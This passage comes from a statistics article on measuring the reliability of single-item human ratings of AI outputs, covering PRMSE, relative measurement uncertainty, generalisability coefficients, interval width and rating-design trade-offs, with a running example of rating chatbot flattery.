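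reliability = 1 − average variance of ratings given the true score / variance of ratings = 1 − 1.40/2.00

PRMSE = 1 − average variance of true scores given the ratings / variance of true scores = 1 − 0.42/0.60

Both coefficients are 0.30 here because both regressions are straight lines, which makes each coefficient equal to the squared correlation between ratings and true scores. The expected rating rises by one point for each point of true score, and the expected true score rises by 0.30 points for each point of rating.

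Reliability and PRMSE can differ when a scale has a ceiling. Suppose a third of the replies are at position 1 on a hidden scale of flattery, a third at 2 and a third at 3. Every rater gives a 4 to replies at position 1 and a 7 to all the others, because the rating scale stops at 7. The hidden positions fully explain the ratings, so reliability is 1. But a reply rated 7 is equally likely to be at position 2 or 3, so its posterior variance is 0.25. A reply rated 4 must be at position 1, so its posterior variance is zero. The average posterior variance across all replies is therefore 0.167. The positions have a variance of 0.667, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.167/0.667 = 0.75.

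If the team reports true scores in points on the seven-point scale, both coefficients are 1, because every reply at position 2 or 3 has a true score of 7. A team that uses an ordered model with thresholds therefore has to decide whether to report hidden positions or expected ratings before it converts posterior variance into a coefficient.

When true scores are expressed in points, PRMSE can't be lower than reliability. The true score is by definition the average rating, so the expected rating rises in a straight line with the true score. The prediction of true scores from ratings can follow a curve, however, and the best curve predicts at least as well as the best straight line.

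Some researchers call PRMSE "reliability", and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did so in another paper. They separate the terms because they consider explaining scores and predicting them different in principle. They also advise checking first that the model fits the data, since both coefficients depend on the model being correct.

### Three definitions and 889 datasets

The choice of definition can change how reliable a whole field's measurements appear to be. In *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, Lee (2026) examined how reliable psychological data are, as opposed to how reliable researchers report them to be. Lee analyzed all 930 eligible datasets in a public collection of answers to tests and questionnaires, and obtained valid reliability estimates for 889.

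Lee compares several ways of summarising error when some scores are more precise than others. This happens in AI evaluation when outputs have different numbers of raters. Suppose half of the flattery outputs have one rater, with an error variance of 1.40, and the other half have seven, with an error variance of 0.20. The true-score variance is 0.60 in both halves.

| What the team averages | Average | Coefficient |
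|---|---|---|
| Error variance | (1.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.80 | 0.60/(0.60 + 0.80) = 0.43 |
| Posterior variance | (0.42 + 0.15)/2 = 0.285 | 1 − 0.285/0.60 = 0.53 |
| Information, the reciprocal of error variance | (0.71 + 5.00)/2 = 2.86, equivalent to an error variance of 0.35 | 0.60/(0.60 + 0.35) = 0.63 |

Lee proves that the three coefficients always come in this order and are equal only if the error variance is constant.

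The 0.43 is correct for a team that uses the raw averages, because a few very noisy scores can distort a ranking. If the team uses EAP scores, the correct figure is 0.53, because the model shrinks an output's average more when it comes from one rater, which reduces the effect of the noisiest scores. Averaging information gives the highest value, but Lee doesn't report it for the datasets and notes that researchers have debated whether it is a reliability coefficient.

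In the main comparison, Lee used a strict coefficient for scores without shrinkage and a lenient one for EAP scores. The strict coefficient was below 0.80 in 52% of the datasets and below 0.50 in about one in nine. The lenient coefficient was below 0.80 in only 30%. The strict coefficient was the lower of the two in 97.1% of the datasets, as the theorem predicts, and the differences in the exceptions were tiny. Estimation error accounted for only about 1% of the spread in reliability between datasets. Lee recommends that researchers name the definition they use, report its uncertainty and give a strict coefficient alongside a lenient one.

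These percentages can't serve as a benchmark for single-item ratings of AI outputs. Every dataset had at least three items and 100 respondents, and Lee excluded slider scales with more than 15 response options, such as the 1-to-100 scale Broukhim and colleagues used. The coefficients also describe how well a set of questions distinguishes between respondents. But the ordering of the definitions is the same whether the repeated measurements come from questions or raters.

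### Relative measurement uncertainty

The conversion formula gives a single value for the reliability coefficient, even though both variances in it are estimates. Bignardi, Rogier Kievit and Paul-Christian Bürkner developed a method called relative measurement uncertainty (RMU) that also shows how uncertain the coefficient is.

RMU relies on the way Bayesian software represents a posterior. Instead of a formula, the software produces several thousand random draws. Each draw contains one plausible true score for every output, and scores that fit the ratings better turn up more often. The code in *R/reliabilityRMU.R*, adapted from Bignardi's own, calculates RMU from these draws as follows:

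1. Put the draws in a table with one row per output and one column per draw, for example 4,000 columns.
2. Shuffle the columns and divide them into two halves, which gives 2,000 pairs.
3. For each pair, correlate the two columns across all the outputs.
4. Report the average of the 2,000 correlations as the reliability, and the narrowest range that contains 95% of them as its credible interval.

The method works for the same reason that a retest does. Two draws for the same output share its posterior mean but vary around it independently. Their covariance across outputs is therefore the variance of the posterior means, 0.18, and each column has a variance of 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60. The expected correlation is 0.18/0.60 = 0.30, which matches the conversion formula. The correlation approaches 1 if the ratings determine every true score almost exactly, because the two columns are then nearly identical,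 and it is close to 0 if the ratings carry no information about the true scores, because each column is then a separate set of draws from the prior.

Analysts can also use the list of correlations to calculate, for example, the probability that reliability exceeds 0.70. The function's documentation, *RMUreliability* (2026), lists these correlations as part of the output, but the published code returns only the average and the interval, so users have to add a line of code to get the probability. Analysts can calculate similar probabilities for alpha. In an example from *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP*, alpha has a posterior mean of 0.785 and a 97.8% probability of lying between 0.70 and 0.90.

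Bignardi tested RMU in three simulation studies, which modeled questionnaires, signal detection and learning from rewards. RMU was generally less biased and more accurate than the alternatives, which were alpha and another coefficient in the first study and split-half reliability in the second. Its 95% intervals also contained the true reliability closer to 95% of the time than theirs did. Bignardi sees a greater advantage in RMU working with most Bayesian measurement models, including those with no known reliability formula. Arslan now prefers RMU to his own method because it comes with an interval.

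*RMU — relative measurement uncertainty* (Johansson, 2025) compared the method with older ones on 100 people's answers to 20 questions scored 0 or 1.

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.750 | 0.678 to 0.818 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Omega, which allows some questions to be better indicators than others | 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Separation reliability, for scores without shrinkage | 0.747 | |
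| Empirical reliability, for EAP scores | 0.761 | |
| Empirical reliability, for scores without shrinkage | 0.792 | |

RMU and alpha have almost identical values and intervals. This suggests the calculation is sound, but it is little evidence about single-item ratings, because each person in the dataset answered 20 questions.

The 0.792 in the last row is probably too high because Johansson used a formula that doesn't suit the scores. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Generalized Log-Linear Poisson Item Response Models for Fluency Scores*, the function Johansson used divides the variance of the scores by the sum of that variance and the error variance. This is correct for EAP scores. But the variance of scores without shrinkage already includes the error variance, so the function counts it twice in the denominator and once in the numerator. For single flattery ratings, it would give 2.00/(2.00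 + 1.40) = 0.59 instead of 0.30. Correcting this lowers Johansson's 0.792 to about 0.74, in line with the other coefficients.

Because RMU pairs the draws at random, each run gives a slightly different estimate. Johansson calculated it 1,000 times from the same 4,000 draws. The estimate stayed between 0.748 and 0.752, but the lower end of the interval varied more, from 0.664 to 0.688. Averaging 50 runs made the results more stable, and Johansson made this the default in his software.

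### RMU depends on the model

RMU measures how well the data determine what the table's rows represent. If the team fills the table with draws of the raters' severity, RMU gives the reliability of the ratings as a measure of raters. The team also has to include the right sources of variance in the model. Suppose one person rates every output twice, and the team fits a model with only an output effect and an error. The output effect includes this person's lasting reactions, so its variance is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. The error variance of the average of two ratings is 0.30, so RMU will be about 1.10/1.40 = 0.79.

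The same average has a reliability of only 0.43 as a measure of what people in general find flattering. The interval around 0.79 doesn't account for this difference, and more draws or outputs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Generalisability coefficients with an interval

A model with separate effects for outputs and raters lets the team calculate a coefficient for each intended use. Each posterior draw contains a value for every variance component, which the team can put into the formulas for generalisability and dependability. Repeating this for all the draws gives a posterior distribution for each coefficient. The table shows three invented draws from a study in which the same people rate all the outputs once.

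| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Rater severity | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Personal reactions + residual | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Generalisability, one rater | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Generalisability, nine raters | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Dependability, nine raters | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

With 4,000 draws, the middle 95% of the values in a row would be the credible interval for that coefficient. The bottom rows are predictions for nine raters and can be computed even if nine people didn't take part. The team could also count how many draws give a value above 0.80 for eight, ten or twelve raters, and choose the smallest number of raters for which the coefficient exceeds 0.80 with, for example, 90% probability. The Spearman–Brown formula gives one best guess for each number of raters, so the planner would have to add any margin of safety by hand.

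In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) apply this approach to variance components from an AI evaluation. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. They put the ratings and the pupils' learning gains on a common scale, squared the difference between each rating and the gains, and divided the variance of these squared errors among transcripts, aspects of teaching, models, prompts and their combinations. They report the posterior median and 95% interval for each source's share of the variance.

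| Source of variance in the errors | Median share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Prompt | 0.02 | 0 to 0.58 |
| Aspect of teaching | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.62 |
| Model × aspect × transcript | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| All four together, plus residual | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.29 |

Each share is a ratio of variance components, like a generalisability coefficient. Hardy and Kim also use generalisability theory to ask how many models and prompts an evaluator needs for a stable result. They study the error of language models, so the values don't indicate how reliable human ratings are.

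A wide posterior for a variance component means that the researchers don't know how large the component is, not that the component is sometimes large. Hardy and Kim interpret the wide interval for prompts as a sign of brittleness, meaning that prompts occasionally cause large errors. A simpler explanation is that a handful of prompts is too few to show how much prompts in general differ, just as five raters are too few to show how much raters differ in severity. The interval for the seven aspects of teaching is equally wide, while the one for transcripts runs only from 0 to 0.03.

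Their results also show why the team has to calculate the coefficient within each draw. In any draw, the shares of all the sources add up to 1, but the published medians add up to only 0.91. Putting each component's median into the coefficient formula would combine values that may never occur together.

Other measures of agreement can get an interval in the same way. At every posterior draw, *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calculates how closely each pair of raters agrees, so it can show whether one pair really agrees less than others or whether there is too little data to tell.

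All these coefficients depend on the prior, most of all when the data contain little repetition. *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) presents three models that jointly estimate agreement between raters and consistency within raters, and advises refitting them with different priors because the choice may change the estimates substantially. The flattery team could run the analysis once with a prior that favours small differences in severity between raters and once with a prior that favours large ones. If five people rated every output, the output variance and the generalisability coefficient would barely change, but the severity variance, and with it the dependability coefficient, could change considerably.

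## When does a narrow interval go with an unreliable rating?

Converting posterior variance into a reliability coefficient also requires the variance of the true scores. An evaluator might hope to do without it and report only the width of the credible interval. The argument is that a narrow interval shows little remaining uncertainty, which means that the ratings contain little measurement error, so width can replace a reliability coefficient even for a single question.

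No published evaluation seems to make this argument in full, but some come close by treating the precision of an average as consistency. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models what percentage of an object's pixels must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. They measure the consistency of the models' answers by the standard error of the mean, which shrinks as answers accumulate even if the answers stay just as scattered. Among the roughly 85 people who answered before seeing any drawings, for example, the average answer was 60%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The standard error of that average is only about 2.5 points, but two people's answers would differ by about 26 points on average if the answers follow a bell curve.

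*SocialVeil* (2026) compares average human ratings with an automated evaluator's and interprets small differences between their confidence intervals as "a high degree of consistency". But two raters can have the same average and the same interval even if their ratings of individual conversations don't correlate.

### Precise averages of unreliable ratings

Suppose the flattery team collects 400 replies from one chatbot and has a different person rate each one. As before, the chatbot's replies vary as much as outputs in general. The variance of the average rating is 2.00/400 = 0.005, so the 95% interval for the chatbot's average is 0.28 points wide. With 10,000 replies, it would be 0.06 points wide. Each rating still has a reliability of 0.30, because collecting ratings of other replies doesn't make any one rating more accurate.

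The team can also spend the same 400 ratings on fewer replies.

| Design | Width of interval for the chatbot's average | Reliability of each reply's score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 replies, 1 rater each | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 100 replies, 4 raters each | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 5 replies, 80 raters each | 1.38 | 0.97 |

The interval gets wider as the scores get more reliable. In the last row, the team knows almost exactly how flattering the five replies are, but five replies are too few to show how flattering the chatbot usually is. Someone who judged the ratings by this interval's width would prefer the first design, even for finding the most flattering reply.

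*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) analyses human speech instead of AI outputs, but its design resembles the last row, with 80 raters for each of 140 samples. The average of the 80 ratings is almost free of noise (alpha was at least 0.976 on every criterion), while a single rating of fluency has a reliability of only 0.37.

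In *One Sentence, One Drama* (2026), 20 people rated AI-generated short dramas that eight methods produced from 50 prompts. The 95% intervals for the methods' average scores were 0.23 to 0.37 points wide. The 20 evaluators' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 to 0.86, which implies a reliability of only 0.16 to 0.23 for one evaluator under the Spearman–Brown formula. These scores combine eight qualities, so a single question would probably be even less reliable. Two methods had the same reliability of 0.85 but interval widths of 0.23 and 0.36, so width was a poor guide to reliability even within this study.

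The interval around a reliability coefficient can be narrow even when the coefficient is low. The interval for the psychiatrists' pooled ICC, for example, runs from 0.245 to 0.293, which Jafari and colleagues rightly describe as "stability at a low reliability level".

### Outputs that hardly differ

The interval for a single reply, like the one for the chatbot's average, can be narrow even when ratings are unreliable. In the running example, the single-reply interval is 2.54 points wide and reliability is 0.30. If the true scores had a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.60 and the raters made exactly the same errors, the interval would narrow to 0.94 points and reliability would fall to 0.04.

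As with the restrained chatbot, the interval was almost as narrow (0.96 points) before anyone rated the reply. What we know about a reply can come from the other replies, so a narrow interval doesn't imply little measurement error.

Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, show that apparent reliability can depend heavily on including unusual outputs. Three people rated 209 recordings of conversations with a customer-support voice agent, 57 of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. On audio clarity, the average rank correlation between pairs of raters was 0.47 for all the recordings but only 0.07 for the 152 undamaged ones. The undamaged recordings averaged 4.59 out of 5, which left little room for them to differ. A hierarchical model would probably give each of them a narrow interval, even though the raters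 barely agreed on how to rank them.

Sayyad and colleagues argue that the low agreement coefficients in their study reflect this lack of variation rather than real disagreement. As evidence, they cite questions on which over 90% of an AI judge's ratings were within one point of the average of the three human raters, which doesn't show whether the raters agreed with each other. The raters' average scores for clarity differed by up to 1.12 points, so they did disagree, at least about how strictly to score.

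### One rating per output

Even if the team knows the total variance, the interval's width doesn't determine the reliability when each reply has only one rating. The posterior variance equals total variance × reliability × (1 − reliability), which is the square of the standard error used with Kelley's formula. The table applies this to a total variance of 2.00 and a reply rated 6 in a collection that averages 4.

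| True-score variance | Error variance | Reliability | Width of 95% interval | Interval for the reply rated 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.05 | 1.21 | 3.5 to 4.7 |
| 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 2.54 | 3.3 to 5.9 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.77 | 3.6 to 6.4 |
| 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.54 | 4.1 to 6.7 |
| 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 5.3 to 6.5 |

An interval 2.54 points wide can result from a reliability of 0.30 or 0.70. Intervals are narrowest when the ratings are almost perfectly reliable or almost completely unreliable. The model's estimate is based almost entirely on the rating of 6 in the first case and on the average of 4 in the second.

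All five rows fit the ratings equally well, assuming that true scores and errors both follow bell curves. Collecting more replies would only confirm that the total is 2.00. The model's answer therefore depends on its prior for how the total divides into true differences and error. A model that assumes differently shaped distributions for true scores and errors can also produce a definite answer, but that answer depends on the assumed shapes.

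Participants in the study by Nemitz and colleagues also stated their colour threshold only once, so the standard deviation of 23 points could mean that people have different standards, or that they have no firm standard and picked a number.

Economists face the same problem when they have only one error-prone measure of something. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026) explains that a second measurement solves it if the two sets of errors are unrelated. Dividing the covariance of the two measurements by the variance of the first gives the reliability of the first, even if the second is much noisier. The flattery team's second rater therefore doesn't need to be as careful as the first.

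Without a second measurement, researchers can repeat their analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities and report the value at which their conclusion changes, which the paper calls the breakdown reliability. For the reply rated 6, the estimated true score is 4 + 2 × reliability, so the team can say that the true score is probably above 5 only if reliability exceeds 0.50. Readers then know how reliable the ratings must be for the conclusion to hold, but not whether they are that reliable, because the exercise, in the paper's words, "cannot manufacture that external information".

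### Effects missing from the model

So far, each rating has come from a different rater. In practice, a team might ask ten people to rate 40 replies each. If these ten happen to be generous, the 400 ratings will be too high on average, and having the same people rate more replies won't correct that. The variance of the chatbot's average is now 0.30/10 for rater severity plus 1.70/400 for everything else, or 0.034, so the interval should be 0.73 points wide. A model without rater effects treats the 400 ratings as independent and gives a width of 0.28.

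If each of the ten people rated 1,000 replies, the correct width would fall only to 0.68, but the model without rater effects would give 0.06. The first step of the argument fails here because that interval is narrow even though a lot of uncertainty remains.

Published data suggest that errors of this size are realistic. The intervals in *One Sentence, One Drama* account for differences between evaluators and between prompts. Judging by the reported standard deviations, intervals calculated as if each method's 1,000 ratings were independent would have been about a third as wide.

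*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people choose between stories by different language models. In each of its 18 comparisons, all seven judged the same 20 pairs of stories, giving 140 judgements. Some people consistently favoured the reasoning models, and in some pairs one story drew most of the votes. Allowing for both patterns made the intervals much wider, and only 5 of the 18 then excluded an even split.

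The missing effect can come from conversations as well as raters. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that intervals for average human ratings of chatbot messages became at least 10% wider when the analysis accounted for the similarity between messages from the same conversation.

Leaving rater effects out of a model is especially risky when researchers compare groups of raters. If one generous person rates 50 texts, the model treats those 50 high ratings as independent evidence about that person's group. *Who and What?* (2026) repeated an earlier analysis of how raters' characteristics relate to their ratings in POPQUORN, a set of annotated texts. The original model had effects for texts but not for individual raters, and every significant result disappeared once rater effects were added.

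### Raters who prefer different chatbots

When the same people rate both chatbots, their severity doesn't affect the comparison, but their reactions to each chatbot's general style still do. Suppose ten people each rate 40 replies from each of two chatbots, and 0.10 of the 0.50 variance in personal reactions comes from reactions to the chatbot as a whole. The interval for the difference between the chatbots should then be 0.66 points wide. A model that includes severity but not these reactions would give an interval about 0.36 points wide.

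*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much a result can change when it is tested across annotators instead of items. Three annotators rated the outputs of eight systems. The usual analysis averages the annotators' ratings and tests whether the differences between systems hold across many benchmark items. It gave very strong evidence that the systems differed (F = 18.62), and 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly. When the paper tested whether the differences would hold for other annotators, F fell to 0.59 and no pair differed significantly.

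With only three annotators, the second analysis can detect only large, consistent differences, so it doesn't prove that the systems are equally good. But all three annotators agreed on which system was better in only 5 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the 7 we would expect if each had chosen by tossing a coin. The usual analysis gave narrow intervals because the benchmark had many items, but having many items provided no information about how other annotators would judge.

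### Mistakes that all raters share

A model can't account for an effect that is the same for every rater and every reply. Suppose everyone scores flattery 0.1 points too high, perhaps because the question's wording leads them to expect it. Every interval moves up by 0.1 and keeps its width, and reliability stays at 0.30. With 400 replies and 400 raters, the 95% interval for the chatbot's average would contain the correct value only about 71% of the time. With 10,000 of each, it would almost never contain the correct value, because the interval would be much narrower but still centered about 0.1 points too high.

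Raters can also share a mistake that affects some replies more than others, such as taking warmth for flattery. More ratings of the same replies can't reveal a mistake that every rater makes.

Evaluators can look for such mistakes by changing something that shouldn't affect the rating, or something that should. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of judges who favour whichever of two answers they see first. These judges contradict themselves when the evaluator swaps the answers. Sayyad and colleagues instead made a change that should lower the rating, distorting recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the sound. People's average clarity rating fell by at least a point for all eight recordings they tested, while the AI judge's fell by that much for none. The flattery team could rewrite some replies in a warmer tone without adding praise and check whether the ratings rise.

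### Uneven error

Intervals have one advantage over a single reliability coefficient, since they can differ from one output to the next. Suppose half of the replies are plainly flattering or curt, with an error variance of 0.40, and the other half are sarcastic or ambiguous, with an error variance of 2.40. The average error variance is still 1.40, so the overall reliability of a single rating is still 0.30. But using each half's own error variance gives a reliability of 0.60 for the clear replies and 0.20 for the others.

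With nine raters per reply, a model that assumes equal error variances gives every reply an interval of 1.38 points. A model given the two error variances produces intervals of 0.80 points for the clear replies and 1.68 for the ambiguous ones. The first model's intervals are therefore too wide for the clear half of the replies and too narrow for the ambiguous half.

Williams, Martin and Rast (2021), in *Putting the individual into reliability*, developed a Bayesian model that estimates a separate error variance for each person in repeated measurements. It assumes that the logarithms of these variances follow a bell curve, so extreme estimates shrink towards the average. Putting each person's error variance into the usual reliability formula gives a separate value for that person.

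They applied this to reaction times, where error is the variation from one trial to the next. In a task where 121 people counted the digits on a screen, the overall reliability of a single trial was 0.21, but individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.51. For about half the participants, the 90% credible interval excluded the overall figure. In another task, where 47 people indicated the direction of an arrow, the largest error variance was more than 20 times the smallest, and individual reliabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.55.

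These participants each completed dozens or hundreds of trials, far more than the number of ratings an AI output usually gets. Nine ratings of a reply give a very imprecise estimate of its error variance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about half to almost four times the estimate. Shrinkage helps, but with one rating per reply, the error variance of each reply can't be estimated, and the intervals can differ in width only because of assumptions built into the model.

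Williams and colleagues suggest that researchers could exclude unreliable individuals, but also that the variability may be worth studying in its own right. Studying it seems better for AI outputs, because a large error variance may mean that a reply is ambiguous or divides people. Dropping such replies would make the evaluation look more reliable by removing the hard cases.

Raters can differ in accuracy too. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated how language models responded over time to a user with worsening delusions. Three raters agreed almost perfectly on whether the model recognised the problem (weighted kappa 0.91 to 0.95), but the fourth agreed with them less (0.68 to 0.70). The overall ICC for a single rater was 0.82, which understates the reliability of the three and overstates that of the fourth. If kappa works roughly like a correlation here,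 the three have a reliability of about 0.93 and the fourth about 0.51, although part of that gap is because the fourth rater gave higher scores.

Small samples can make equally consistent raters look different. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that three evaluators matched their earlier judgements 89% of the time overall, with one at 67% and the other two at 100%. These percentages would fit as few as three repeat judgements per person, in which case a single changed judgement could explain the whole difference.

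Reliability can also vary along the scale, which a single coefficient doesn't show. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a benchmark may have high overall reliability because it separates weak models from strong ones, yet be useless for comparing the strongest models if they answer nearly everything correctly. A flattery question may likewise fail to distinguish between replies that almost everyone rates 7.

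### When is a precise average enough?

The strongest defense of using interval width is that many evaluators want to know whether one chatbot flatters more than another on average, not how much a single output flatters. Random errors in individual ratings largely cancel out in an average, so the answer can be clear even when agreement between raters is low.

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior diabetes clinicians answered patients' questions about glucose sensor data. They then rated each other's answers and a chatbot's from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which. Each of the 288 answers got three ratings. For clinical accuracy, a single rating had a reliability of only 0.087, but the chatbot's answers scored 0.56 points higher on average than the clinicians', with a 95% interval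 from 0.46 to 0.66.

The published averages and standard deviations imply that the gap between chatbot and clinicians accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the accuracy ratings, which is about as much as their entire reliability of 0.087. The ratings therefore showed which source was better on average, but may have shown nothing about which of the chatbot's answers were more accurate. The pattern was similar for overall quality, where a single rating had a reliability of 0.272 across all the answers, but only 0.154 among the chatbot's and 0.045 among the clinicians'.

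The interval is probably too narrow. Guo and colleagues allowed for differences in the clinicians' severity, but not in how much each clinician preferred the chatbot's answers. If this preference varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.82, and the chatbot would still be rated higher. A preference for polished writing shared by all six clinicians would be harder to rule out, although the length of the answers did not explain the overall gap.

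Unreliable single ratings can therefore still be used to compare the averages of two chatbots, or two versions of one, and to check whether an average exceeds a limit. The evaluator needs enough raters as well as enough outputs, a statistical model that includes the ways raters differ, and some reason to think the raters don't share a relevant bias. It also helps to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If the smallest difference that matters is half a point, an interval of 0.28 points is precise enough, however unreliable a single rating is.

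Averaging many ratings can give each chatbot a narrow interval, but it ranks the chatbots reliably only if their true averages vary enough compared with the error. With 400 ratings per chatbot, each from a different person, the error variance of an average is 0.005. If the chatbots' true averages have a variance of 0.10, the averages have a reliability of 0.10/0.105 = 0.95 for telling chatbots apart. If that variance is only 0.002, the reliability is 0.29 and the ranking is mostly noise, even though the intervals are just as narrow.

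Reliability also matters when researchers express differences between averages in standard deviations, as they often do to compare studies. A gap of half a point between two chatbots is 0.35 standard deviations of single ratings, but 0.65 standard deviations of true scores. Two studies could therefore find the same gap in points but report different effects because one had noisier raters.

That argument fails when somebody uses the scores of individual outputs, for example to pick the most flattering replies, to remove harmful ones, or to test whether people trust flattering replies more. A hospital that wanted to use the chatbot's most accurate answers as templates could not rely on the clinicians' ratings to find them. Even the average of three clinicians' ratings had a reliability of only 0.22 for accuracy, and much of that came from the difference between the chatbot and the clinicians.

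## How should an evaluation with single-item ratings be designed and reported?

A team should decide what it will do with its scores before it recruits raters, because that decision determines both the coefficient it needs and the best way to distribute the ratings. In their guidelines, ten Hove and colleagues reduce the choice of an intraclass correlation (ICC) to four questions:

1. Did raters score several outputs each, or did every output have its own raters?
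2. Does the team need the scores themselves, or only their order?
3. Will it use single ratings or averages?
4. Did every rater score every output?

The answer to the third question depends on how the team will use the scores later, not on how it collects data now. A team that plans to rely on one rating per output still needs several ratings of some outputs to find out how reliable one rating is.

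### How to spend 1,200 ratings

Suppose the flattery team can afford 1,200 ratings of one chatbot's outputs, each by a different person. As before, this chatbot's outputs vary as much as outputs in general. The last column assumes that true scores and errors follow bell curves.

| Design | Reliability of each output's score | Width of 95% interval for the chatbot's mean | True scores of the 12 top-rated outputs, in points above average |
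|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 outputs, 1 rater each | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 400 outputs, 3 raters each | 0.56 | 0.20 | 1.31 |
| 240 outputs, 5 raters each | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| 120 outputs, 10 raters each | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.21 |

The best of these designs for ranking the outputs is the worst for estimating the mean, as with the 400 ratings in the previous section. Error adds 1.40/1,200 to the variance of the mean in every row, but the contribution from differences between outputs rises from 0.60/1,200 to 0.60/120.

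A team that wants a dozen clear examples of flattery should use more than one rater per output but fewer than ten. With one rater per output, many of the top scores are due to generous raters. Using ten makes the scores accurate but leaves the team only 120 outputs to choose from.

These figures leave out the cost of producing outputs. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends including costs and searching for the best combination of outputs and raters per output within each budget. For the chatbot's mean, the best number of raters per output is √(cost ratio × error variance / output variance), where the cost ratio is the cost of an output divided by the cost of a rating. If each output is a long agent run that costs as much as ten ratings, this gives √(10 × 1.40/0.60), or about five raters.

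Studies of real evaluations also find that the best split depends on the purpose. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating every document once with rating half as many documents twice, and found that single ratings consistently produced more stable rankings of the systems. This fits the table, because a ranking of systems depends on their averages.

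The best split between more texts and more raters per text can change when human ratings serve as an answer key. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models by how closely each matched human judgments. Adding texts was better when the measure was which model won on more texts, but adding raters was better when it was the average distance from the human ratings. With the distance measure, even a test with 1,000 texts needed at least 25 raters per text to show a significant difference, and few test sets have 25,000 human ratings.

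Using fewer raters would also widen the interval for the chatbot's mean, from 0.16 to 0.46 points if 24 people each rated 50 of the 1,200 outputs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect. When its analysis accounted for how raters behave across texts, the best number of raters per text rose from 9 to 20 in a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings.

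### A mixed design

The first design in the table can't separate output variance from error, and the other three can't separate lasting disagreement from momentary fluctuation. A mixed design solves both problems and weakens the main estimate only slightly.

Suppose the team collects 950 outputs and randomly selects 50 of them for a panel of 20 people. Four panel members rate each of these 50 outputs, in varying combinations, and each member rates ten. The other 900 outputs get one rating each, from 900 other people. Two weeks later, the same panel members rate 25 of the 50 outputs again, in a new order and without seeing their earlier answers. The total is 900 + 200 + 100 = 1,200 ratings.

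| Part of the design | What it identifies | Value in the example | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 outputs rated once | Total variance | 2.00 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 50 outputs rated by four people each | Outputs | 0.60 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| | Rater severity | 0.30 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| | Personal reactions + residual | 1.10 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| 25 of those outputs rated again | Residual | 0.60 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
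| | Personal reactions | 0.50 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The interval for the chatbot's mean, estimated from the 900 single ratings, is 0.18 points wide. It would have been 0.16 points wide if the team had used the whole budget for single ratings. The repeats also show whether the panel became stricter between sessions. *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* describes models for yes-or-no ratings with the same structure of outputs, raters and occasions.

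The panel's results apply to the single ratings only if both groups of raters come from the same pool and follow the same instructions. The 50 outputs also have to be a random sample, because reliability depends on how much the outputs differ.

Even with 200 panel ratings, the reliability of a single rating remains quite uncertain, with an estimate of 0.30 and an interval from about 0.16 to 0.46. To get an average with a reliability of 0.80, the team would need 21 raters if the lower value is right, but only five if the upper value is. The team would learn almost nothing from 15 outputs with two raters each, because the interval would run from below zero to about 0.69.

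ten Hove and colleagues give a real example, in which six raters assessed the communication skills of 29 student clinicians, with two raters per student. The ICC for a single rating was 0.72, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.90. The variance due to rater severity was even less certain. It was estimated at 1.09, and its interval ran from −0.55 to 2.73, although a variance can't be negative.

The number of raters per output also affects how precisely the team can estimate reliability. In *Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs*, Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove simulated studies with 384 ratings to plan a check of a Dutch questionnaire on young suspects' risk of reoffending. The 95% interval for the ICC was 0.20 wide on average with two or four raters per person and 0.23 with eight. It was also wider when ratings were in three categories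 rather than continuous, and when reliability was low.

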